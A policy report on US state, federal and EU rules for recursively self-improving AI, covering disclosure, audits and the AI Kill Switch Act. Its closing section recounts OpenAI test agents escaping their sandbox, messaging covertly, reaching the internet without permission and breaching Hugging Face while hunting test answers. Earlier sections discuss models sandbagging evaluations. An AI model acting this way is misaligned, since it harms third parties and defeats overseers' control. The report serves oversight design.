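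- An AI system discovers a more efficient algorithm, and engineers use it in training.

In the fifth activity, agents choose and run experiments, but people approve each training run for a new model. In the sixth, a system designs and trains its successor without any human decision. Only the sixth is full RSI, though the other five could all contribute to a compounding speed-up.

The table applies the wording of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act's first trait, Khanna's summary and television explanation, the Beijing statement, OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI's "5×" means five times the 2024 pace for several months. Anthropic's "2×" means twice the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, with further acceleration likely.

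| Activity | Sanders-Casar bill | Khanna's plan | Beijing statement | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tuning of settings | Possibly | No | No | Only at 5× | Only at 2× |
| AI-written code that people review | Probably | No | No | Only at 5× | Only at 2× |
| AI-made training data | Possibly | Unclear | No | Only at 5× | Only at 2× |
| AI-discovered algorithm used in training | Probably | Probably not | No | Only at 5× | Only at 2× |
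| Agents run experiments, people approve each training run | Yes | Unclear | Yes, if people only approve | If superhuman, or at 5× | Only at 2× |
| System trains its successor with no human decision | Yes | Yes, without agency approval | Yes | Probably | Probably |

Sherman's amendment would give an unclear answer in nearly every row.

The answers for the Sanders-Casar bill assume that automating part of the research is enough for the ban to apply. If a court required automation of the whole process, the first four activities would be illegal only if they revealed a capacity to "greatly accelerate" research. Tuning settings is a doubtful case either way, because a simple search program may not count as AI. Reviewed AI-written code is a stronger case, since Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code.

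AI-made training data is hard to classify under Khanna's definition. The model helps teach its successor, which sounds like AI that people no longer train. But engineers choose the problems, run the training and decide whether to keep the result. A law could resolve this by stating whether "training" means writing the data, running the computers or deciding what the new model should learn.

The fifth activity is the hardest case, and companies are moving towards it. A person who approves a training run may have read the plans closely, questioned the agents' results and refused earlier versions, or may simply have signed. A signature alone should not satisfy the Beijing statement, which requires assistance as well as approval.

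Full RSI would probably meet the companies' thresholds, but this isn't certain. OpenAI equates its Critical level with fully automated research, but a system that built its successors slowly might meet neither of the company's two indicators. Under Anthropic's threshold, the system might be too expensive to count as a replacement for the research staff. A law that used the companies' numbers would have the same gaps.

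The table simplifies by listing activities, whereas the Sanders-Casar bill and the Beijing statement limit abilities. A company that used a very capable model only to answer customers' emails might still break the rule if the same model could automate AI research in another setting. The activities in the table would then be evidence of the model's abilities rather than the offence.

### Speed and human involvement

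A limit on speed can allow work that a requirement for human involvement forbids, and vice versa. Suppose one laboratory has few chips and lets an AI system build successors with no human decision, but progresses at half the 2024 pace. At a second laboratory, engineers approve and help with every training run, but AI makes research six times as fast for a year. The Beijing statement forbids only the first laboratory's work, while OpenAI's lagging indicator forbids only the second's.

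Which laboratory is more dangerous depends on the harm. The first has nobody to notice if a model passes harmful goals to its successor. The second may produce powerful models faster than governments can respond, and its engineers may have less and less time to understand what they approve. A law aimed at both dangers would need both kinds of limit.

### Broad wording and nominal approvers

A broadly worded ban can stop useful work along with dangerous work. An AI system that is good at finding faults in training code can speed up both safety research and the development of more capable models. Anthropic, for example, has used AI agents to study how a weaker model might supervise a stronger one. A ban on the capacity to accelerate AI research would cover that work even if the project made AI safer.

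The bill would have the department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. That might work for a narrow skill, such as knowing how to make a particular weapon. Removing the ability to do AI research would be much harder, because that ability consists largely of programming, mathematics and planning, which customers pay for. To remove it, a developer might have to make the model worse at nearly everything.

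A ban that most companies were already breaking would also let officials prosecute a company they disliked and ignore another doing the same work. Inspectors can't weigh an AI system's capacity to accelerate research, but they can identify and weigh the materials that nuclear law controls, so nuclear law avoids some of this problem.

Narrow wording leaves more room for evasion. If the law prohibited training without human approval, a company could let agents do all the work and have a manager sign off on each new model. With a new model every four weeks, the manager would sign 13 times a year. At half an hour each, that would be six and a half hours of human involvement in a year of AI development.

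Khanna's plan would require an agency's approval, which is harder to get than an employee's. But a company would need the agency's approval only for activity that counted as recursive self-improvement. If the law treated any employee's approval as proof that the AI was not improving itself, the company could avoid the agency by having an employee sign off.

A company could also get around a narrow law by arguing about the word "itself". It might use one model to design a second and a third to train the second. No model would have improved itself, but the group would have built its successor without human work. An American law would need to cover successors, as the Beijing statement does, and should apply to groups of models working together.

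The signature problem is partly fixable. A law could name the decisions that people must make, such as what the new model should learn, which data to use and whether the test results justify continuing. It could require approvers to see the underlying results instead of a summary written by the agents, and protect them if they refuse approval. Inspectors could then check how long each review took and whether anyone had ever refused. They could also plant flaws in the agents' work, as Pistillo and colleagues suggest, to test whether the approvers notice.

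Even a careful reviewer may not understand a method that thousands of AI agents developed in a week. Lawmakers would then have to choose between slowing the research to a speed people can follow and trusting other AI systems to check it. If they required human approval without making that choice, companies could decide for themselves how much a reviewer must understand before approving.

Legislators could also match the breadth of a definition to its legal consequences. The Sanders-Casar bill instead attaches its heaviest penalties to one of its broadest definitions. A broad definition that includes reviewed code and AI-generated data does limited harm if it only requires a company to keep records or report to a regulator. A prison sentence needs a much narrower definition, such as knowingly starting a large training run in which nobody made the decisions the law reserves for people.

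### Prospects in Congress

President Donald Trump opposes both bans and licensing. The Standard reports that his Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring companies to get a licence before they release new models, though it includes some national security measures. In September he told the UN General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". An executive order cannot override an act of Congress, but Trump would probably veto the Sanders-Casar bill.

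The Republican leadership in the House took a similar position. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* reports that Speaker Mike Johnson wanted any limits to be voluntary. He had also said that Congress was "less qualified" than the people building the technology. That is a fair point about technical details, but an expert agency could partly address it, and the companies still have a financial interest in continuing.

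The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original House sponsors, wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the party's agenda on the first day of the new Congress. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill because unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January.

Not all supporters of AI regulation want this bill. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call. Congress could also turn to narrower proposals, such as the Monitoring Act or the AI Kill Switch Act. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* favours a committee of both chambers to deal with automated AI research. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026)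 report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a select committee would have to overcome resistance inside the party, because some incoming committee leaders fear losing their authority over AI.

Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Even if every Democrat supported a ban, overriding a veto would take up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

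## Disclosure laws and proposals for AI used inside AI companies

Congress has passed none of the proposed bans on self-improving AI, but California, New York and Illinois already have laws that require AI companies to report on models they use internally. That use could one day include recursive self-improvement (RSI). The state laws mainly concern dangerous behaviour by internal models. They don't require a company to report how much of its research is done by AI or how fast that research is moving, and several proposals from 2026 try to fill this gap.

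### Who the state laws cover

The three laws use the same thresholds. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the Sanders-Casar pause would begin. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Most duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model, so the law can apply to it even if it never releases anything.

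Like the Sanders-Casar limit, this one will cover fewer of the capable models as training becomes more efficient. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 2027, but it cannot adopt the updates itself.

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois Governor J. B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that it takes effect on the same day as New York's law, with some duties starting in 2028.

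### What companies must report about internal use

Each large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally" and the danger that an internal model will get around human oversight. The company must follow its own framework, and if it makes a significant change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

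Developers must also publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model. California and Illinois both define deployment as making a model available to a third party. A company that used a model for a year to build its successors, and never released it, would not have to publish a report on it.

The main duty for internal models is to report confidentially to the state. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Lawmakers originally planned to make such assessments public, but they dropped this requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. In New York, the summaries will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and in Illinois they will go to the emergency management agency.

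How much officials learn depends largely on the company, which decides what to assess and how to summarise the result. SB 53 gives the California office no express power to demand the underlying data. It also lets the company choose a different reporting schedule, as long as it is reasonable, whereas in Illinois the agency has to agree to the change.

A bigger limitation is that the reports cover catastrophic risk, which California defines as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model does so by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. Illinois copied this definition, and New York's is very close to it. California's definition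 does not mention faster research. A company may include automated research if it thinks this could lead to losing control of a model, but it does not have to give figures.

The rules on reporting incidents have a similar gap. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But an incident generally qualifies only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer might therefore not have to report an agent that broke into another company's servers but hurt nobody. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier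 AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) calls recent behaviour of this kind a "warning shot".

| Law | In force | Report on internal use | Incident deadline | Independent audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Every three months, or on another schedule the developer sets | 15 days | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Every three months | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
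| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Every three months, or on another schedule the agency accepts | 72 hours | Every year | $1 million, then $3 million |

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. Under the version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed, auditors may read unredacted documents, and companies may not tie auditors' pay to the result. Auditors check whether a company has complied with the law and with its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

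A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would go further by having the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) license auditors who also judge whether a company's precautions are adequate. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that the draft did not require companies to follow the auditors' recommendations. An aide to Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, said the final version would require them to.

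New York's new office can write rules that require additional safety reports, so it could probably demand figures on AI-led research without waiting for the legislature. No other American regulator appears able to impose a disclosure duty for RSI as quickly.

SB 53 also protects employees from retaliation for reporting serious dangers, but only if they are responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team might be the first to notice agents running research without supervision, but would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

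### The European code of practice

Developers can follow the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and, by the time a model reaches the EU market, a report on its risks. They must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

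The code comes closer to addressing RSI than SB 53 because it lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities signatories should consider when identifying risks. Signatories should also assess risks throughout a model's development. But the Act's duties mostly depend on placing a model on the EU market, so a model that a company keeps for its own research may never require a full report.

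The companies' compliance documents reflect this uncertainty. OpenAI (2026) says it was the first American company to sign the code, but the framework it wrote to comply with the code and SB 53 mainly covers models deployed externally. It covers internal models only "in some cases", where the danger is that a model will get around oversight. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi repeats a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's equivalent document has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

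### The staff statement and the Monitoring Act

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes their request for an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

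The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown, which probably made it easier for executives to sign. Their request also implied some way for people outside the companies to measure automation, since nobody can deliberately pace it if only the companies can observe it.

A month later, two members of the House of Representatives introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a response to the statement, which by then had more than 1,300 signatures. The sponsors are George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes three provisions:

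- CAISI would track how well AI systems can research and develop later AI models on their own.
- Federal evaluators could request a developer's internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review and the methods behind those estimates.
- Federal tests of a frontier model before its release would have to measure its ability to do AI research autonomously.

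The bill would track work on "subsequent AI models", so it clearly covers successors. Asking for the methods is also useful. If one company counts a change as reviewed when an engineer has read it, and another when an automated test has passed, officials need to know that to compare the two percentages.

But taking part would remain voluntary. The bill creates no new regulatory mandates for companies, according to Harrigan's office, as reported by MeriTalk. Evaluators would gain the authority to make requests, but a company could presumably turn down a request or leave the testing. Companies with the most alarming figures would have the strongest reason to refuse or withdraw. The tests also come late, because a company may use a model for research long before it plans a release. Like the bans, the bill will lapse in January unless Congress acts first.

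### OpenAI's proposals

In its June blueprint for federal law, OpenAI proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate the most capable models before release and treat recursive self-improvement (RSI) as an urgent priority. Independent technical assessments would keep policymakers informed about progress towards RSI. The evaluations would be mandatory, but CAISI could only recommend precautions and would have no power "to approve or block deployments", as quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. In return, Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

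The Institute for Security and Technology objected that the proposed evaluations depend on measures of RSI that do not exist, and that CAISI would develop them together with the companies it was measuring. A company could also release its model if CAISI missed the deadline, so an understaffed agency would have little influence. The institute worried most that Congress could cancel state laws in a day while a working federal system might take years, leaving neither in force in the meantime.

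OpenAI has since asked for more. Chris Lehane, who runs its global policy work, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement (RSI) is not happening and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. He calls for mandatory national rules, including common measures of progress towards RSI. He also wants companies to notify any organisation whose security their models break through during development or testing, if the models gain material access to its protected systems or confidential information. This would cover the agent that broke into another company's servers, even though nobody was hurt.

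The same month, OpenAI proposed international technical standards with common measures of recursive self-improvement (RSI) and rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review. Infocom, a Greek technology site, reports that each government would decide whether to adopt the standards into law, and that OpenAI does not intend them as a licensing system or as mandatory checks before release.

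Requiring a review when a specified event occurs is a useful compromise between reports that go unread and an automatic ban. But the choice of reviewer and what the reviewer can require matter as much as the event that triggers the review. If OpenAI could review itself and then continue, the requirement would add little to its existing policy.

### Evaluators with employees' access

Anthropic publishes long reports on its models, but Dario Amodei admitted in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). On 12 September he offered outside evaluators permanent access comparable to employees' access. They would check whether Anthropic followed its safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training, according to The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026). Sam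 Altman quickly promised the same at OpenAI, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

Anthropic put the offer into practice in October through an agreement with METR, which now has the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more flexible during talks. If Anthropic redacts something, METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redaction was justified.

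Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair about access but not about power, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic picked METR. Anthropic's proposal for federal law would partly solve this problem through a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to companies. The Decoder reports that the system is meant to stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator.

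METR still cannot see details of model architecture, which could matter for recursive self-improvement. If a new architecture made training more efficient, an evaluator who knew nothing about it might struggle to tell how much of a speed-up came from AI-led research.

By November, Amodei wanted federal law to include embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists them among five principles for legislation, along with speed limits that would prevent full RSI. To enforce a speed limit, regulators would need regular figures from inside every company it applied to.

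### Why a disclosure duty can use a looser definition

Lawmakers writing a ban have to decide in advance which work is illegal. They can leave that question open in a disclosure law, because companies report facts and officials decide afterwards which ones matter. If an engineer let AI write training code, her company would record how much of the code AI wrote and how much of it people reviewed, and she would not need to know whether a court would call this self-improvement.

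A disclosure duty that is worded too broadly creates only some paperwork for companies, as with the register proposed in Beijing. If the duty leaves out something important, a regulator with rule-making power, like New York's, can add it the following year.

The reports could also help lawmakers word a later ban. Lawmakers do not yet know whether AI systems will take over the direction of AI research gradually or at a clear point, such as the first training run for which no human chose the data. A year of comparable reports from several companies would help answer that question.

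Even a loose definition has to be clear enough for companies to apply. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled. A disclosure duty for AI research can avoid that delay by listing things that companies can count, though it would still have to define a few terms, such as "human review". That could mean that a person examined the work and could have rejected it before it took effect.

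### A possible disclosure form

The state laws and federal proposals provide most of the material for a single form. It could apply to the large frontier developers that the state laws already cover:

| Subject | What the company reports | When | How an evaluator checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Share of code changes and experiments that no person reviewed, and the typical review time for the rest | Every three months | Draws random samples from the logs and plants faults |
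| Agents' work | Workdays by agents and by people, and the longest agent run without human instructions | Every three months | Compares the totals with computing records |
| Model progress | Scores on a fixed set of tests for every frontier model, released or not | Within seven days of the end of training | Repeats some of the tests |
| Resources | Staff and computing power used for training, experiments, safety work and customers | Every three months | Compares the figures with accounts and data-centre records |
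| Decisions | Who chose the new model's goals and data, who approved the run, and which proposals they refused | Before each large training run | Interviews staff in private |
| Internal use | What the model may do without permission, and which safety tests it has passed | Before it starts AI research | Inspects its access rights |
| Forecast | Expected pace of progress, and expected share of research led by AI, over the next year | Every three months | Compares it with earlier forecasts and internal plans |

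Quarterly reports suit figures that change slowly, and companies already send summaries to California every quarter. But quarterly reports are too infrequent for new models. If a generation took four weeks, as in OpenAI's example of dangerous acceleration, a company could finish three between reports. The form therefore requires some notices when a company finishes or starts using a model. If companies also waited 14 days before using a new model for research, as Anthropic has promised to do, a seven-day deadline would give the regulator a week with the test scores before the model began to help build its successor.

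The table has a row on forecasts because Anthropic based its declaration that it had crossed its own threshold partly on what it expected from future models. OpenAI also makes such forecasts. According to Fortune (2026), it believes it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. A regulator that knew of such plans could prepare its tests in advance.

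CAISI should receive the complete form, with a copy for the state offices. An evaluator not chosen by the company would check it on site and tell CAISI about any refusal of access. Twice a year, the public would get a shorter version with ranges instead of exact figures and a statement from the evaluator on whether they were accurate. Congress would have to make the form compulsory, because CAISI's agreements with companies are voluntary.

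The figures are most useful in combination, because neither the share of unreviewed code nor the test scores would be enough alone. Suppose two companies both report that nobody reviews 60% of their code changes. Model scores are rising at the usual pace at the first company and twice as fast at the second, although the second company's staff and computing power are growing no faster than before. Officials should visit the second company first, because its unreviewed work is more likely to be speeding up progress.

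### Trade secrets and help to rivals

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information from rivals and malicious users. But CNA reports that the information a company most wants to protect may be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

The form reduces this problem by collecting results rather than methods, so a company would report that its new model scored higher without explaining how it trained the model. SB 53 is also a precedent for protecting the reports, since it exempts summaries of internal risk from public records requests and restricts them to officials who need them. The law also requires a company that redacts a document it has to publish to explain why and keep the original for five years.

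Confidentiality offers only limited protection. A rival who learned even a bare test score would know that a breakthrough was possible, and an office holding such scores for every leading company would be an obvious target for spies. Officials may also leave for jobs in the industry. The regulator should therefore collect no model weights or training code, and evaluators should read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises. Illinois allows companies to impose similar conditions on auditors.

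Companies already publish some of these figures when it suits them. OpenAI announced its ratio of agent work to human work, and Anthropic has told investors about its faster progress. Rivals can react to that news, but regulators lack a complete set of figures from every company.

### Gaming the figures

Companies can improve a figure without improving the thing it measures. Suppose a company makes 10,000 code changes a week and nobody reviews 4,000 of them. If it paid someone to spend ten seconds approving each unreviewed change, the unreviewed share would fall from 40% to zero with about 11 hours of work a week. The form therefore also requires typical review times, and evaluators would plant faults to see whether reviewers catch them.

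Test scores, by contrast, give companies a reason to understate their models' abilities. A company that expected a high score to bring closer scrutiny could train its model to do badly on the tests, or the model might hide its abilities without being trained to. Evaluators could compare the scores with the model's performance in the company's daily work, since it is hard for a company to hide an ability from them while relying on it for research.

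Companies have more reason to game the figures they submit under a reporting law once a legal limit depends on them, so the figures may become less reliable. Regulators would benefit from collecting them for a year or two before a limit takes effect, so that they have a record of what honest figures looked like. However, companies that expected a limit might shade their reports from the start.

False reports also need a serious penalty. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of the minimum annual revenue needed to count as a large developer, and a much smaller share of the leading companies' revenue. Zvi thinks even billion-dollar fines would probably not be enough by themselves, and wants the government to be able to force compliance. For example, a regulator could forbid a company from starting its next large training run until it filed an accurate report.

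### Disclosure as a substitute for limits

Companies may support disclosure because it is the mildest rule available. Zvi fears that politicians will pass a transparency law, announce that they have dealt with the risk and never return to the subject. OpenAI's blueprint would increase that danger by taking away states' power to regulate the same risks. A federal disclosure law would be safer if it overrode only state laws that required the same reports and left states free to set limits.

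Lawmakers could also set the consequences of certain answers in advance. If a company reported a large training run in which no person chose the goals or approved the data, the law could require an independent evaluator to examine the new model before the model did any research. If progress exceeded 1.5 times its earlier pace for two generations in a row, the company could be required to report monthly and explain the increase. These rules would not require a legal definition of RSI. Emergency shutdown orders would need separate powers and stronger evidence.

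The larger risk is that the duties start too late. Illinois's first audits are due in 2028, and by then Claude might be doing nearly all of Anthropic's research, if Benjamin Todd's extrapolation is right.

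## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident and the AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when they left a restricted test environment and entered the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the models to attack a real company. According to OpenAI's first statement (2026), the models were looking for the answers to the test. The attack injured nobody, and the models obtained a limited amount of private data.

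The incident is a useful test of disclosure rules because American law probably did not require OpenAI to report it. Two days after OpenAI admitted its role, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the federal government order a company to slow or shut down a model after a serious incident.

### Who knew, and when

Most of the dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Information on when the attack happened comes from a later Hugging Face report, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The date of OpenAI's conference talk comes from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

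| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and agents reaching the internet without permission | That team |
| 4–5 July | Agents cause an outage; OpenAI opens a security incident, makes repairs and later resumes testing | OpenAI's security team |
| 9–13 July | Agents attack outside systems, including Hugging Face's | Nobody at OpenAI, as far as its account shows |
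| By 16 July | Hugging Face detects and contains the intrusion | Hugging Face and law enforcement |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an AI agent that it cannot identify | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | Neither company yet knows of the connection |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own systems | OpenAI's security team |
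| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face again, and they find that their investigations overlap | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
| 28–29 July | OpenAI adds that the models had used four accounts on other services, and names outside reviewers | The public |
| 5 August | OpenAI describes events since May at a security conference | The public |
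| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report and discloses the warning signs its team saw in late May | The public |

OpenAI announced its role only a day after finding the connection. But Hugging Face also knew by then, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret for long.

The longer delay was inside OpenAI. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand how important the messages were. OpenAI now says that some early signs should have led to a faster response. Its 21 July statement did not mention those signs. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had given the exact date of the attack.

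Outsiders have not checked what OpenAI knew in May. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine the models' behaviour, but only from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local reports that the reviewers agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the incident.

### Which reports the law required

California's 15-day reporting rule was already in force, but a state emergency official told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, are less certain. They think the models may have deceived OpenAI in the sense the law requires, and that the exception for tests may not apply, since OpenAI had not designed its test to provoke an attack on a real company. The incident must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe,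 which is the hardest condition to meet.

European law came closer to requiring a report. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The code of practice gives them five days to report cybersecurity breaches. However, these duties depend on placing a model on the market, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the model mainly responsible for the attack was internal.

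GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI already sold, also took part. OpenAI may therefore have owed the AI Office a report on that model's smaller role, and the deadline, five days from 20 July, would have been 25 July. The Commission could not have fined OpenAI for missing it, because its enforcement powers over such models began on 2 August, as The Next Web reported.

Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew whose models were responsible. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. No law required OpenAI to tell the public that it had lost control of its models during testing.

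State officials then investigated to find the missing facts. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced a joint demand by 15 states, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena on 24 August. A subpoena can produce more detail than a short incident report, but officials can only use it once they know about an incident. In a separate case, outside researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had passed messages through a dormant German wiki for two months. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and later filed a report with the European Commission.

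### What an earlier duty would have changed

Suppose the law had required a report within 72 hours whenever an agent reached the internet without permission, even if it did no harm. The report on what the OpenAI team saw in late May would have been due on 3 June at the latest, five weeks before the attack began. If the 72 hours had started only when OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, the report would have been due on 8 July, one day before the attack.

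Officials might not have acted on the report, and California's emergency office has no power to stop a test. The report would probably have helped more inside OpenAI, where someone would have had to write down what the agents were doing and ask other teams what they had seen. The people who handled the July outage might then have known about the messages before testing resumed.

A duty to monitor the tests could have done more, since a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. OpenAI already used software to check its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing what had happened.

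Hugging Face could also have investigated more easily if it had known whose models were responsible. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the material, so it switched to a model it could run itself. After the two companies connected the attack to OpenAI's models, OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models for defensive work.

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced hacking or biological skills, or expose a failure of safety measures. A company dealing with an emergency could send a brief notice first and the details later. OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen the state's AI law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

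### What the Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The Act covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company falls under the Act if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue requirement could exempt a model in its first year on sale. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), would update the definitions of covered systems and companies every year.

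Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users or a single account, and shut the system down. The sponsors say companies would also have to be able to throttle a model, but the bill's text only tells DHS to consider requiring intermediate measures, such as slowing a model, giving it less computing power, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

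A company would have to report a "covered incident" to DHS within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Covered incidents include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. They also include any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

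The homeland security secretary could order the company to take proportionate action after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determining that a covered incident had occurred. The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that DHS would not get direct access to the company's servers.

The company would also have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and operating records, notify users and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site.

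The duty to preserve records begins only with an order, which may be too late. In early July, OpenAI's repairs erased the agents' message board before the people in charge understood what it was. A duty to keep records from the first sign of an incident would protect such evidence.

Penalties would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions, such as defying an order. For a company with the minimum revenue, 25 days of penalties at the higher rate would equal a year's revenue from the system.

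The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends in early January.

### Whether the Act would have applied

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026) cites two recent incidents and says the bill addresses the problems they caused. The bill probably would not have covered either incident.

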